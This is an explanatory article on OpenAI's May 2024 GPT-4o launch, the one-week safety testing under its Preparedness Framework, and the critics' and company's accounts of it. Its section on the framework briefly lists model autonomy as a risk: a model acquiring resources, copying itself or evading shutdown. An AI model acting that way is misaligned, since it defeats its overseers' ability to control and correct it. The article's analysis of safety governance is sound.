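# OpenAI's GPT-4o launch of May 2024 and the dispute over its safety testing

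## OpenAI, GPT-4o and the Preparedness Framework

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, launched the AI model GPT-4o on 13 May 2024. Before the launch, it tested the model under its Preparedness Framework, a set of rules it had published five months earlier for measuring catastrophic risks from its models and limiting their release. In July 2024, the Washington Post reported that OpenAI had compressed those tests into one week to meet a launch date its leaders had already set, and that some safety staff felt pressured to hurry. OpenAI spokesperson Lindsey Held replied that the company "didn't cut corners on our safety process", but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams.

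OpenAI and the employees who complained agree on most of the facts, including that the testing took one week. A representative of the Preparedness team, the OpenAI staff who run the framework's tests, confirmed this to the Post and called the timing "squeezed", but said that a week was enough to finish. The two sides disagree about the purpose of testing before a launch. If the purpose is to run a set of tests and have the results before release, then OpenAI did that, by its own account. One person told the Post, "We basically failed at the process," and the employees who complained seem to have wanted a process that could have changed the launch date.

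### What GPT-4o was

The "o" in GPT-4o stands for "omni". OpenAI's launch announcement, *Hello GPT‑4o* (2024), described a single neural network that takes in any mix of text, images, audio and video and produces text, images and audio. ChatGPT could already hold a spoken conversation by chaining three models. The first turned speech into text, GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 wrote a reply, and the third read it aloud. With GPT-4, the average delay was 5.4 seconds, and GPT-4 received only a transcript, without the speaker's tone or any background noise. GPT-4o processed the sound directly and answered in about a third of a second on average, close to the pace of human conversation.

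OpenAI said GPT-4o matched its existing GPT-4 Turbo on English text and code, and outperformed it in other languages, images and sound. It also cost developers half as much, and OpenAI made it available to free ChatGPT users. The modest gain in text matters for the dispute because a model that reasons about as well as one already on the market is unlikely to have suddenly gained a skill such as designing weapons. According to the Post, the employees who were dismayed by the rushed testing expected GPT-4o to pass.

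On 13 May OpenAI released less than it had demonstrated. People could give the model text and images and get text back. OpenAI held back the new voice mode, which had sung and given dramatic readings in its demonstrations, saying that audio brought new risks and needed more work on safety, usability and infrastructure. The company planned to give voice to a small group of paying users in late June, but on 25 June it postponed this by a month "to reach our bar to launch" (Engadget, *OpenAI has delayed its seductive ChatGPT voice assistants*, 2024). OpenAI said it was improving the model's ability to refuse certain content and preparing its systems to serve millions of people, so safety was only part of the reason for the delay. The small group got voice at the end of July. Axios (2024) reported that by then OpenAI had brought in more than 100 outside red teamers, people who deliberately try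 to make a model behave harmfully, who spoke 45 languages between them. The launch date in the dispute is therefore the date for text and images, since voice had a separate and looser schedule.

OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT around the release of GPT-5, then restored it after some paying users asked for more time. It later announced that the model's final retirement from ChatGPT would be on 13 February 2026, and that developers' access would not change for the time being (OpenAI, 2026).

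### What the framework measured

In July 2023, before it had a framework, OpenAI joined six other companies, including Google, Meta and Anthropic, in a voluntary pledge to test AI systems before release, partly through independent experts, and to report publicly on their capabilities and limits, according to the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). The detailed text, the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), limited the testing commitment to models more powerful overall than the industry's current best, such as GPT-4. That wording leaves room to argue that GPT-4o was not covered, but OpenAI did not make that argument. Held told the Post that the company had tested GPT-4o to comply with the commitments.

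OpenAI released its 27-page *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* on 18 December 2023 and presented it as another way of keeping that pledge. The company called the framework's risk thresholds "speculative" and said it would keep refining them.

OpenAI defined a catastrophic risk as one that could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage, or severe harm or death to many people. This includes existential risks, which threaten humanity as a whole, but also less extreme ones. The framework did not cover racial bias and other everyday harms of chatbots, which an older division of the company handled, so a good result under it does not establish that a model is safe in the ordinary sense.

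OpenAI sorted catastrophic risks into four categories and set four risk levels for each: low, medium, high and critical. Its own rules barred the release of a model rated high or above.

- **Cybersecurity** covers help with breaking into or disrupting computer systems. A model is high if, for example, it can find valuable weaknesses in well-defended systems and show how to exploit them, with no human help.
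- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats** (CBRN for short) covers help with making such weapons. One route to high is a model that gives meaningful help to someone with only basic training, such as an introductory university course in biology, in creating a known threat.
- **Persuasion** covers a model's power to change what people believe or do.
- **Model autonomy** covers acting without human direction, which could let a model acquire resources, copy itself or evade a shutdown. A model is high if it can carry out open-ended machine-learning work, on the code a company really uses, that would be a significant step towards improving itself.

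OpenAI also undertook to keep looking for dangers outside these four, under the heading of "unknown unknowns".

The differences between the levels are easiest to see in the persuasion category, because its points of comparison are familiar. The last column of the table below gives the consequence of each level if the model remains at that level after OpenAI has added its safeguards.

| Risk level | What the model can do | What OpenAI may do with it |
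|---|---|---|
| Low | Persuade about as well as a low-quality article | Release it |
| Medium | Persuade about as well as typical human writing, such as an opinion piece in a reputable newspaper, or a conversation with an ordinary person | Release it |
| High | Persuade as well as a "country-wide change agent" | Develop it further, but not release it |
| Critical | Convince almost anyone to act against their own natural interest | Neither release it nor develop it further, except to make it safer |

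OpenAI's reasoning for the table was about cost. Strongly persuasive content is rare because it takes people a lot of work, whereas a model can produce anything up to its own skill level for almost nothing. OpenAI thought a model rated medium would be like a large, very cheap and moderately skilled workforce, useful to scammers and election campaigns. A model rated high could change the results of elections.

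Medium and high ratings thus have very different consequences, but OpenAI did not clearly define the line between them. It did not define a country-wide change agent or say how many minds such an agent changes. In *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, a long, mostly favourable review, Zvi Mowshowitz called the persuasion levels "far too vague" and wanted OpenAI to specify how many people a model should be able to persuade, of what, and under what conditions. Without such detail, a rating depends a good deal on the judgement of whoever assigns it. This matters for GPT-4o because persuasion was the only category in which OpenAI rated the model above low.

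GPT-4o was subject only to the beta version of the Preparedness Framework, much of which OpenAI has since changed. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) removed persuasion from the framework and cut the levels to two, high and critical. Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company was rewriting the rules again by August 2026. In September 2026, OpenAI gave a model its first critical rating, for cybersecurity, in *Path to Astra*.

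### How a model gets its ratings

A scorecard lists each category's risk level before and after OpenAI adds safeguards, in columns labeled "pre-mitigation" and "post-mitigation". Safeguards can mean training the model to refuse dangerous requests, removing material from its training data, or letting only trusted customers use it. Testers run the same tests on the model with and without these safeguards.

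For the pre-mitigation rating, OpenAI told its testers to look for the worst case they knew how to produce, by writing prompts tailored to each danger and giving copies of the model extra training for that misuse, with no safeguards in place. Trying to bring out the most a model can do is called elicitation. A low rating is only as reliable as the elicitation behind it, because a model that fails a task when asked casually may succeed after a week of careful prompting. Mowshowitz welcomed the promise to push models to their limits but remarked that keeping it would be neither fast nor cheap. Mowshowitz also argued that no small team can find everything the internet will find after release, so a company should set its thresholds with a margin for what its testers miss.

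OpenAI uses the rating before safeguards to decide how tightly to guard the model against theft, because a thief could strip the safeguards off. The rating after safeguards determines whether OpenAI may release the model. A model's overall rating is that of its worst category, even if it does well in the other three.

OpenAI published a sample scorecard with invented ratings, in which a model scores medium on persuasion before safeguards and low after them. One of the sample tests listed underneath measures whether articles by the model shift people's views on a political issue more than articles by human writers do. Another checks whether the model can write an email that tricks employees into handing over their login details. For biological threats, OpenAI proposed giving one group of trained biologists a search engine and another group a search engine and the model, to see which group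 wrote better instructions for developing a dangerous agent. Tests like these are laborious because someone has to recruit participants, sometimes with doctorates, schedule them and mark their work, though computers can run some of the other tests alone.

### Who tests and who decides

The Preparedness team runs the tests, keeps the scorecard up to date and sends a monthly report up the company. It was tiny at the start. Axios' *OpenAI touts ‘scientific approach’ to measure catastrophic risk* (2023) counted four people on the day the framework came out, including the head of the team, Aleksander Madry, who hoped to reach 15 or 20. (Whether the team still exists is itself in dispute. The Financial Times reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had disbanded it in July, and OpenAI says that it remains, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*.)

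The team sends its reports to the Safety Advisory Group, a body of OpenAI staff from across the company. OpenAI's leaders appoint the group's members and chair in consultation with the board of directors. The group weighs the evidence and recommends what to do. Under the framework, its recommendations should be as targeted and undisruptive as possible without compromising safety, with a pause in development or release as a last resort. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive names, then makes the decision. The board automatically receives the documents and may reverse the decision. OpenAI (2024) described the same arrangement in a safety update eight days after the GPT-4o launch.

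OpenAI illustrated how the framework works with a hypothetical case. The Preparedness team finds that a newly trained model poses a high persuasion risk before safeguards. The chair of the Safety Advisory Group accepts the evidence, so OpenAI must protect the model from theft, for instance by foreign disinformation groups, and may not release it until safeguards reduce the risk to medium. The team draws up a plan, the group agrees with it, the chief executive approves it and the board lets the approval stand. Continued testing puts the post-mitigation risk at medium, a qualified outside auditor, if OpenAI can find one, confirms the rating, and OpenAI releases the model.

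The framework is less reassuring about what happens when people disagree. OpenAI said its leaders can decide without the Safety Advisory Group, which has no power to "filibuster". Mowshowitz worried about this lack of vetoes and wanted the testers, advisers, leaders and board each to be able to block a risky release. He compared the arrangement to the space shuttle Challenger launch, when engineers could advise against launching but could not stop it.

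On paper, the ban on releasing a model rated above medium binds the chief executive as much as anyone. But the ban depends on the scorecard's ratings, and the Safety Advisory Group sends changes to the scorecard to the company's leaders for a final decision. The people who want to launch a model therefore also decide the rating that would block it, unless the board overrules them.

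## What the framework required before a launch

OpenAI wrote most of the December 2023 framework as things it "will" do, such as run tests, send reports and arrange audits. For the weeks before a launch, these commitments amount to one firm ban and several duties without a deadline. A company could fit its final tests into one week and still comply with the wording of every commitment, though it would find it harder to show that the tests were adequate.

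### The ban on release

The framework bans the release of any model that still rates above medium risk with its safeguards in place. If OpenAI expects a model to reach high risk before safeguards, it must also hold back the release until it has safeguards that bring the risk down to medium.

The ban also indirectly affects timing. If OpenAI may release only models that score medium or below, it may not release a model that has no score. OpenAI wrote no explicit rule that a launch must be delayed if test results are late, and this is the closest the text comes to one. The ban leaves open how thorough the tests must be and whether they must cover the exact version that the public gets.

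Mowshowitz was mostly content for OpenAI to release a model that exactly reaches medium, but not one that merely hasn't reached high in the company's own tests. He numbered the levels from 1 (low) to 4 (critical) and contrasted a model that is solidly a 2.0 with one that its developers have adjusted until it scores 2.9. Both would pass, and the shorter the testing, the harder it is to tell from a pass which of the two a company has.

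### What OpenAI had to test, and when

OpenAI promised to run its tests "before, during, and after training", often enough to catch any meaningful change in ability, including whenever a model's effective compute more than doubled. Effective compute is the computing power used in training, adjusted for improvements in algorithms. Mowshowitz preferred this to the policy of a rival developer, Anthropic, which had committed to testing only at every fourfold increase.

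How much the last round of tests must cover therefore depends on the earlier rounds. A week may be plenty for testers who have followed a model throughout its training, because they mainly have to catch what has changed since they last looked, but it is very little if the last round is their first serious look. The phrase "after training" also sets no deadline, so tests run a month after a launch would satisfy it. Only the ban on release forces OpenAI to finish some tests before launch.

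OpenAI's most demanding promise was to test the "worst known case", including a version of the model fine-tuned (trained further) for a particular misuse. It promised tailored prompts only "wherever appropriate", but put no such condition on fine-tuning. *Scaling AI Safely*, a Federation of American Scientists review of OpenAI's and Anthropic's policies, counted this promise among the "costly signals" that the companies were serious.

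According to Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, no other AI company had committed to as much. In *AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models*, Adler argued that companies underestimate the risks if they never train a version to show how much it could help someone do harm, such as design a new bioweapon. Daniel, a commenter on the post, recalled telling colleagues in 2022, when their team was starting work on such tests, that the tests would be "worse than useless" if fine-tuning never became an important part of them. Presumably he worried that people would become less cautious once a model passed.

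To fine-tune a model, testers have to assemble specialised data, on virology for example, and then train the model on it (Goldbach, 2025). They would need to have the data ready beforehand to do this within a one-week test.

### Who had to see the results

The Safety Advisory Group, the company's leaders and the board all receive the Preparedness team's monthly report, and any of them can change how often it comes. If the evidence points to a new rating, the group's chair sends the leaders the case for it and proposed next steps.

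OpenAI designed this procedure around changes in risk, so it fits a product launch poorly. A model that stays at a familiar risk level might never give rise to a case, and no clause requires the group to discuss every launch. OpenAI was clearer in its safety update of 21 May 2024, where it wrote that the group makes recommendations "ahead of deployment".

The monthly reports are also far enough apart that the team could finish its tests just after one report and the company could launch the model before the next. OpenAI created a fast track for urgent cases, but it covers only severe risks that develop quickly, not launches that are coming up soon. The team can send its results early, but the readers are not guaranteed any time to review them. Because the leaders may decide without the group, they do not have to wait for its advice.

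The board's power to reverse a decision had a similar weakness, because OpenAI did not provide for a pause before a release in which the board could read the documents. The board could order the company to withdraw a model afterwards, but by then people would have been using it.

### Audits, drills and biology experts

OpenAI promised that "qualified, independent third-parties" would audit its tests by repeating them or checking the methods, but it set no date. The Safety Advisory Group would decide how often audits happened, and the leaders or the board could ask for one. A model could therefore be tested and released before any auditor looked at it.

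The group was also to call for safety drills to rehearse for fast-moving emergencies, partly to see how the company would hold up against "the pressures of our business or our culture". So OpenAI had recognised, five months before GPT-4o, that commercial pressure could distort a safety decision. But it recommended a minimum of one drill a year, so it could have kept to the schedule without holding any before the GPT-4o launch. Mowshowitz liked the plans for drills and audits in principle, but thought they would be "easy to ignore" if OpenAI was not serious about them.

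The Washington Post's description of some of these duties does not match the framework's text well. In a report that the Sun Journal reprinted, the Post wrote that the framework calls for human evaluators, including biologists with doctorates, and third-party auditors, "if risks are deemed sufficiently high".

The trial with biologists appears only in the sample scorecard, which OpenAI labelled as purely illustrative, next to a similar trial with undergraduates. OpenAI offered these trials as examples of good tests and did not commit to running them. They also don't require a high risk rating first, which would make little sense because the trials could be what reveals a high risk. In the sample scorecard, they are part of the evidence for the model's low rating for CBRN threats.

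The Post's condition for using auditors resembles OpenAI's hypothetical case, in which an auditor checks a model that had posed a high persuasion risk. The actual rule on audits is broader, covering the scorecard tests in general. The Post thus made the biology trials sound more compulsory than they were and the audits sound less compulsory than they were.

### No minimum time

In the framework, OpenAI set no minimum time for testing a model before launch, or for the Safety Advisory Group to review the results. The periods it did specify don't apply to the time between finishing a model and launching it. Besides the monthly reports and yearly drills, the group's membership rotates every year. In a second hypothetical case, the Preparedness team forecasts that a model will become a critical cybersecurity risk within six months, and OpenAI stops training it until safeguards are ready.

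Early policies of this kind covered when and how often to test. The evaluation organisation METR compared three of them in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* and found that they typically called for tests during training, before deployment and after it.

Proposals to set a minimum length for testing came later. In April 2025, Adler proposed a "minimum testing period" in the newsletter *Clear-Eyed AI*, so that careful companies would not fall behind hasty ones. In July 2025, the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI described at least 20 business days as appropriate for most serious risks and most testing methods. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, a list that miclchen compiled with an AI model's help and spot-checked, includes the code's figure. The list also shows that outside testers have often had only about a week. METR,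 for instance, had seven days with an early version of OpenAI's GPT-4.5. But outside testers usually examine only some of a model's risks, so their testing times are a poor guide to how long a developer needs for a full set of tests.

Without a minimum testing period, testers get whatever time remains between the finished model and the launch date, so the people who choose that date also choose how long the testing lasts. The case for leaving time out of the rules is that a fixed period would probably be too long for a small update to a well-studied model and too short for a new kind of model. A company could also let 20 days pass without learning much.

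### Letter, purpose and good faith

Suppose the law requires a landlord to have the boiler inspected before tenants move in, and an inspector comes the day before. The landlord has complied with the letter of the law. But if the inspector had only ten minutes and could easily have missed a leak, the inspection did not serve its purpose. And if the landlord would have let the tenants move in whatever the inspector found, the landlord was not acting in good faith, even if the inspection was thorough.

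The same standards apply to a safety framework, and each needs different evidence. Comparing the text with what the company did and when shows whether it followed the letter of the framework. Judging whether the tests served their purpose requires knowing what they were, how hard the testers pushed the model and what they might have found with more time. Good faith depends on what the leaders would have done with a bad result, which is hard to observe when the results are good. The company's plans from before the tests and its behavior on other occasions offer some evidence.

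An honest team with too little time may follow every rule and still miss a dangerous ability. A company may also run excellent tests when its leaders have no intention of acting on the results. Nobody disputes that OpenAI ran tests, so the employees who complained to the Post seem to have been concerned with more than literal compliance with the framework.

The Federation of American Scientists considered the gap between the spirit and the text of these policies a basic weakness. The policies are voluntary, their thresholds are loose and safeguards cost money, so a developer has a reason to read any ambiguity in its own favour. The federation thought that more specific thresholds and more openness would help somewhat. It noted that OpenAI had not committed to publishing its scorecards, which makes it difficult for outsiders to check whether the company follows even the text of its policy.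 But it also saw a risk that too much precision would lead developers to "check the boxes" instead of using their judgement.

### A one-week test against each promise

A hypothetical company sets a launch date, gets the finished model a week beforehand and runs all its remaining tests in that week. The table below lists OpenAI's main promises.

| Promise | What would break the wording | What a short test puts at risk |
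|---|---|---|
| Release only models rated medium or below after safeguards | Releasing a model with a higher rating or no rating | Testers may miss an ability that would have made the rating high |
| Test before, during and after training | Leaving all the tests until the last week | Testers may not notice what changed in the final version |
| Test the worst known case | Testing no fine-tuned versions | Testers may have no time to fine-tune the finished model |
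| Report to the Safety Advisory Group, leaders and board | Keeping the results from any of them | They may get the results too late to study them |
| Have outsiders audit the tests | Never arranging an audit | Auditors cannot check the results before release |

The middle column does not specify how long testing must last. Testing for a week does not in itself break any of the promises, though it makes several of them harder to keep well. Proving a literal breach would require showing that OpenAI left out something it had promised to do.

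OpenAI has a reasonable answer on testing during training. It said in its launch announcement that it had run automated and human tests throughout. The *GPT-4o System Card*, OpenAI's report on the model's safety tests, adds that outside red teamers had access to successive versions from early March, about two months before the launch. Red teaming is separate from the framework's own tests, but it does mean that people had looked for problems before the final week.

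The promise OpenAI seems most likely to have broken is the one about fine-tuning. OpenAI said in the same launch announcement that it had used "custom fine-tuning" to bring out GPT-4o's abilities. However, a critic, in a post also titled *GPT-4o System Card*, found no mention of fine-tuning GPT-4o in the system card's sections on the framework's tests and outside assessments. That is weak evidence, since OpenAI may have done the work without describing it. Goldbach reports that OpenAI only partly kept its promise, by fine-tuning an older and less capable model instead of its most advanced ones. But the newer models that Goldbach names, o1 and o3-mini, came out after GPT-4o. In the post on testing the most capable versions, Adler also couldn't tell from public reports whether OpenAI was keeping the promise.

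If OpenAI did not test versions of GPT-4o fine-tuned for each kind of misuse, it violated the wording of its own framework. More time before the launch would have helped only if the company had used that time to make those versions.

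## How the tests came to be fitted into one week

By April 2024, OpenAI's Preparedness team could see that it would have little time to test GPT-4o, and one member told the company's leaders. OpenAI kept the May launch date and prepared for a very short round of tests. The leaders therefore knew in advance that testing would be short, and they had several weeks to move the launch.

Most public knowledge of those weeks comes from the Washington Post's report of July 2024, which the Sun Journal reprinted. Other outlets repeated the story without adding new witnesses, as the Washington Examiner did in *OpenAI crunched safety testing in one week to meet new product launch* (2024). Fortune did its own reporting that October, and the journalist Karen Hao covered the launch in *Empire of AI*, a 2025 book about OpenAI.

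### From the April talks to the launch

Outside red teamers tested GPT-4o from early March until late June, about six weeks after the launch. They used an internal tool in the first three of four phases and the full iPhone app in the last. OpenAI could not run the final Preparedness Framework tests until the model was finished.

The Preparedness representative who spoke to the Post said he realised the timing would be tight and raised it in April with company leaders, including Mira Murati, then chief technology officer. They agreed to launch an earlier version of GPT-4o if the tests turned up anything alarming. The Post did not report that anyone at these talks proposed a later launch.

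A few weeks before the launch, the team began "dry runs" so that it could start testing "the moment we have the model". The team therefore didn't yet have the version it was supposed to test, and presumably rehearsed on older ones. It also booked human evaluators in different cities, which cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, according to the representative.

Spending that much money suggests the team took the tests seriously. It also shows how a launch date can become hard to move. Once a team has booked people in several cities for particular days, it can't easily wait if the model arrives late or run an extra round if a result looks odd.

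The team also warned the Safety Advisory Group that it would have limited time to analyse the results. The Post did not report how much time that was. A short review broke no rule, but the warning suggests that the company already treated the launch date as fixed and expected the review to fit around it.

OpenAI invited employees to a party at one of its San Francisco offices to celebrate the new model. According to the Post, the invitation went out before testing began. Red teamers had been at work since March, so the Post probably meant the Preparedness tests of the final version.

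The party has become the best-known detail of the episode, but it is weaker evidence than it sounds. Companies plan parties in advance, and even the employees who complained expected GPT-4o to pass. Under the fallback plan, OpenAI would have had some version of GPT-4o to celebrate even if the final one had failed. The invitation shows that the company was confident about the launch date, but not what its leaders would have done with a bad result.

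The Post gave no dates for the test week, but if the tests ended just before the launch, they began around 6 May. In their Fortune article *Before Mira Murati’s surprise exit from OpenAI, staff grumbled its o1 model*, Kahn, Goldman and Hays (2024) reported nine days, which would put the start around 4 May. Both figures may be right, because the Post was describing the framework's tests, while Fortune's source spoke more broadly of "safety assessments" by several teams. The same source said that people had to work more than 20 hours a day. This probably describes only the worst days, since nobody could keep that up for nine days.

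OpenAI launched GPT-4o on Monday 13 May. The next day, it announced the resignation of Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder who had voted to remove the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023 and then changed his mind. Jan Leike resigned the same week. Leike and Sutskever had led the Superalignment team, which worked on preventing existential risks from far more advanced AI. OpenAI moved the remaining members to other teams.

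In early June, current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter claiming a "right to warn" the public about the risks of AI. They wanted companies to release staff from confidentiality agreements that prevented such warnings.

The Post published its report on 12 July. When asked about it, White House spokeswoman Robyn Patterson said that President Biden expected companies to meet their voluntary commitments on independent testing and transparency. Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research organisation in London, told the Post that outsiders have "no meaningful assurances" that companies faithfully follow their internal policies or use credible methods.

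### The three anonymous critics

The Post described its three critical sources only as people familiar with the matter, who feared retaliation. It did not say whether they worked for OpenAI, let alone on the Preparedness team. One of them said "We basically failed at the process", and the "we" suggests an insider. In one of the later lawsuits, Tech Justice Law Project's *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) attributes this person's remark about the party to "an employee", which is plausible but goes further than the Post did.

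All three were talking specifically about GPT-4o. The Post relied on them for its central claim, that some members of the safety team felt pressured to speed through the tests. Only one of them made the remarks about the party and the failed process. The Post also wrote that "many employees" were dismayed that the company treated its new safety procedure as an afterthought, without giving a number or a source.

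Their account is believable on the main facts because the Preparedness representative, who defended the testing, confirmed most of them. It is less useful for judging how bad the testing was, because none of the three, as the Post quoted them, named a test the team skipped, a result it misread or a rule it broke. The speaker who said the process failed could reasonably have meant that it was rushed or that it could never have changed the launch date, and it isn't clear which.

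### The Preparedness representative

The representative knew more about the tests than anyone else who spoke to the Post. He had been in the April talks and could describe the rehearsals, the bookings and the warning to the Safety Advisory Group. He was also judging his own team's work, so he had a reason to call it adequate. He said the team had the full support of top executives.

His admissions deserve more weight than his reassurances because they were awkward for his employer. He called the timing "squeezed" and said the one-week arrangement was "just not the best way to do it". He recalled the team saying afterwards, "Let's not do it again."

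His claim that a week was sufficient needs more care. According to the Post, he said it was sufficient to complete the tests. That leaves open how hard the testers pushed the model. The claim also conflicts with Fortune's reporting. Kahn and colleagues wrote that the safety testing was "not entirely concluded or verified" at the launch, and that the safety team had reached only a preliminary assessment that GPT-4o was safe. (They also reported a later disagreement inside OpenAI about the model's persuasion rating.)

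Both accounts may be partly true. The team may have run every planned test by 13 May and then spent more time checking the results. But the framework bans the release of models rated above medium, so a launch on a preliminary rating would have depended on the later checks not raising that rating above medium.

### Jan Leike and William Saunders

Leike and Saunders are the only critics in the Post's report who gave their names. Neither was describing the test week in the remarks that journalists have quoted.

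Leike, who resigned within days of the launch, wrote on X that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". He seems to have been describing a longer period than the GPT-4o launch. The sentence as quoted by the Washington Examiner begins with "over the past years", and Leike also wrote that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about its core priorities "for quite some time", as Platformer reported in *OpenAI loses its voice*. He was still a senior figure at the company during the test week, so he may well have known about the rush, but he led a different team and did not claim to have seen the tests.

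Saunders couldn't have seen them as an employee. He resigned on 15 February 2024 (Marcus, *Scoop*), about two months before the April talks. He had spent three years as a research engineer on the Alignment team, which later became Superalignment, according to the Center for Humane Technology's *Former OpenAI Engineer William Saunders on Silence, Safety, and the Right to Warn* (2024).

In a podcast interview that the Post quoted, Saunders said that safety work at OpenAI tended to be "rushed and not very solid" because a new product had to ship on time. If he was right, OpenAI was already fitting safety work around launch dates before GPT-4o, and the week-long test schedule looks less like a one-off mistake.

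Saunders's other public criticism was broader. On a podcast on 3 July, he accused Altman of building the "Titanic of AI" and said that the technology needed more "lifeboats", according to the Inquirer article *Former OpenAI employee*. He told Marcus that he didn't find current AI all that scary but that future AI might become very scary. In September 2024, he told a Senate subcommittee that he had spent three years at a company trying to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work (*Written Testimony of William Saunders*, 2024).

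### Why so few people gave their names

Fortune's sources were also anonymous. They told Kahn and colleagues that they feared breaking nondisclosure clauses in their employment or exit agreements. That fear was reasonable, because shortly after the GPT-4o launch, reporters revealed that OpenAI could ask departing employees to promise never to disparage the company or risk losing equity they had already earned. Hao tells this story in *Empire of AI*, according to the chapter summaries on Pedro Doria's wiki of the same name. One researcher, Daniel Kokotajlo, refused to sign and gave up a life-changing sum.

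Because the sources are anonymous, readers cannot tell how many separate groups of witnesses the articles rely on. Kahn and colleagues wrote that the Wall Street Journal had reported parts of their timeline first and that they had confirmed it independently with multiple sources. That strengthens the evidence, but some of the people who spoke to Fortune in the autumn may also have spoken to the Post in the summer.

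### How OpenAI chose 13 May

The Post reported that OpenAI's leaders set the date, but not why they chose it. Sources told Kahn and colleagues that OpenAI knew Google would announce new AI features at I/O, its developer conference, on 14 May, and would preview a powerful model with abilities similar to GPT-4o's. The sources said OpenAI scheduled its own event for the day before to draw attention away from Google and avoid the impression that its rival was pulling ahead.

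OpenAI denied this. It told Fortune that only its internal safety and readiness processes determine its release dates.

The denial is hard to accept in full because OpenAI held a live event one day before a major rival's conference. Commentators covered the two companies together, as Georgetown University's CSET did that week in *Worth Knowing*. A coincidence is possible, but Fortune's explanation is simpler and came from more than one source. A weaker version of the denial would be easier to believe: that OpenAI wouldn't have launched on 13 May if it had thought the model unsafe.

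Hao gives a similar account. According to the summary on Pedro Doria's wiki, OpenAI wanted to beat Google I/O, answer strong new models from Anthropic and make up for delays to Orion, its next big model. Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, imposed an aggressive schedule. They justified it with "iterative deployment", OpenAI's doctrine of releasing models in stages and learning from how people use them. The Preparedness team had only a short time for its tests, and an internal memo warned that the company was acting irresponsibly by putting release dates ahead of meaningful assessment.

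The memo could be the best evidence, because a worry written down at the time can't have been misremembered to fit a later scandal. But the summary does not give the memo's author or date, and a paraphrase of a book may omit the book's caveats.

According to the summary, GPT-4o, known inside the company as Scallion, began as a cheaper successor to GPT-3.5. It did well enough that OpenAI trained it further and made it a more ambitious model with native audio. This may partly explain why the team was still waiting for a finished model a few weeks before the launch, though none of the witnesses has made that connection.

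### Whether the leaders brought the date forward

The family of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide, makes a stronger claim in a lawsuit against OpenAI. They allege that Altman moved up the deadline to compete with Google and so "made proper safety testing impossible", the Los Angeles Times (2025) reported. According to Daily Citizen's *AI Company Rushed Safety Testing, Contributed to Teen’s Death, Parents Allege*, from the site of a Christian advocacy group, the suit alleges that OpenAI had first planned to release GPT-4o in late 2024, and that Altman changed the date to 13 May after learning of Google's plans.

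Choosing a launch date to beat Google is different from bringing a planned launch forward by half a year. If OpenAI had planned to launch in late 2024, its leaders took away months in which the team could have tested the finished model. If it had always meant to launch in the spring, the team had little time for testing mainly because the model was ready late and the launch date did not move.

The Post and Fortune don't support the claim that OpenAI planned to release GPT-4o in late 2024, but they don't rule it out. The Preparedness representative was already worried about the timing in April, so any big change must have happened by then. Red teamers started work in early March, which would have been early for a release at the end of the year, though a careful company might well start that early. For now, the late-2024 plan is an allegation, and it has less support than the claim that OpenAI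 picked 13 May because of Google.

### Who refused to give the testers more time

A source told Kahn and colleagues that safety teams "pleaded" with Murati for more time. Murati had sometimes delayed launches when safety teams needed longer, despite objections from the commercial side, but this time she said the timing could not be changed.

It isn't clear who had decided that the date couldn't change. If Hao is right that Altman and Brockman imposed the schedule, Murati may only have been passing on their decision. The Carrier complaint alleges that Altman "personally overruled his safety team", but Fortune's source attributed the refusal to Murati, and the Post did not report an order from Altman. He may still have given one, since a chief executive can usually keep a date in place without speaking to the testers directly.

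The testers also had fewer powerful allies than a year earlier. Sutskever had stopped coming to the office after Altman's return in November 2023, and employees who worried about catastrophic risk were leaving in larger numbers, according to the summary of Hao's book.

Fortune's sources described a similar argument over o1, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in September 2024. Altman wanted it out almost immediately after training, partly to impress investors, but many of the teams under Murati thought it wasn't ready. Two members of the board's safety committee, Zico Kolter and Paul Nakasone, replied that OpenAI had tested o1 rigorously and released it safely.

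### Testimony under oath

Several of the relevant people testified at a trial in Oakland, California, in the spring of 2026, but the trial seems to have added little about the test week. Elon Musk, another co-founder, had sued OpenAI, alleging that it had abandoned its charitable mission.

Murati took part in the April talks and reportedly turned down the request for more time, so she would have been the ideal witness. In recorded testimony that the court heard in May, she accused Altman of causing chaos and of telling different people contradictory things (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust*, 2026). These accusations bear on whether his colleagues could trust him, but not directly on how long the testers needed.

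Two other witnesses discussed launches of models other than GPT-4o. Rosie Campbell, who worked on OpenAI's AGI readiness team until 2024, testified that Microsoft released GPT-4 in India through its search engine, Bing, before OpenAI's Deployment Safety Board had evaluated it (Shopifreaks, *Former OpenAI employees testify at Musk trial that company prioritized product launches*, 2026). Tasha McCauley, a former board member, testified that Altman had been dishonest about the launch of GPT-4 Turbo, according to a news report carried by Sarkari Forms. Both accounts fit the pattern Saunders described. Campbell also said that Musk's own AI company, xAI, probably had a worse approach to safety than OpenAI.

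The test week may have got so little attention partly because the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, told the lawyers before the jurors arrived, "This is not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence" (ABC7 News, *Musk v. Altman live updates*). The public account of that week therefore still depends mainly on people who spoke to journalists, not under oath and mostly anonymously.

### What both sides accept and what they dispute

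OpenAI's side and its critics agree that the Preparedness tests took place in one week, that the timing was tight and that the launch was stressful. No one has disputed the representative's account that he raised the problem with leaders in April, that his team rehearsed and booked evaluators, and that the Safety Advisory Group learned in advance that its time would be short. In the Post's report, neither he nor OpenAI's spokesperson denied that the party invitation came before the tests. Both sides seem to accept that the company shouldn't test a model this way again.

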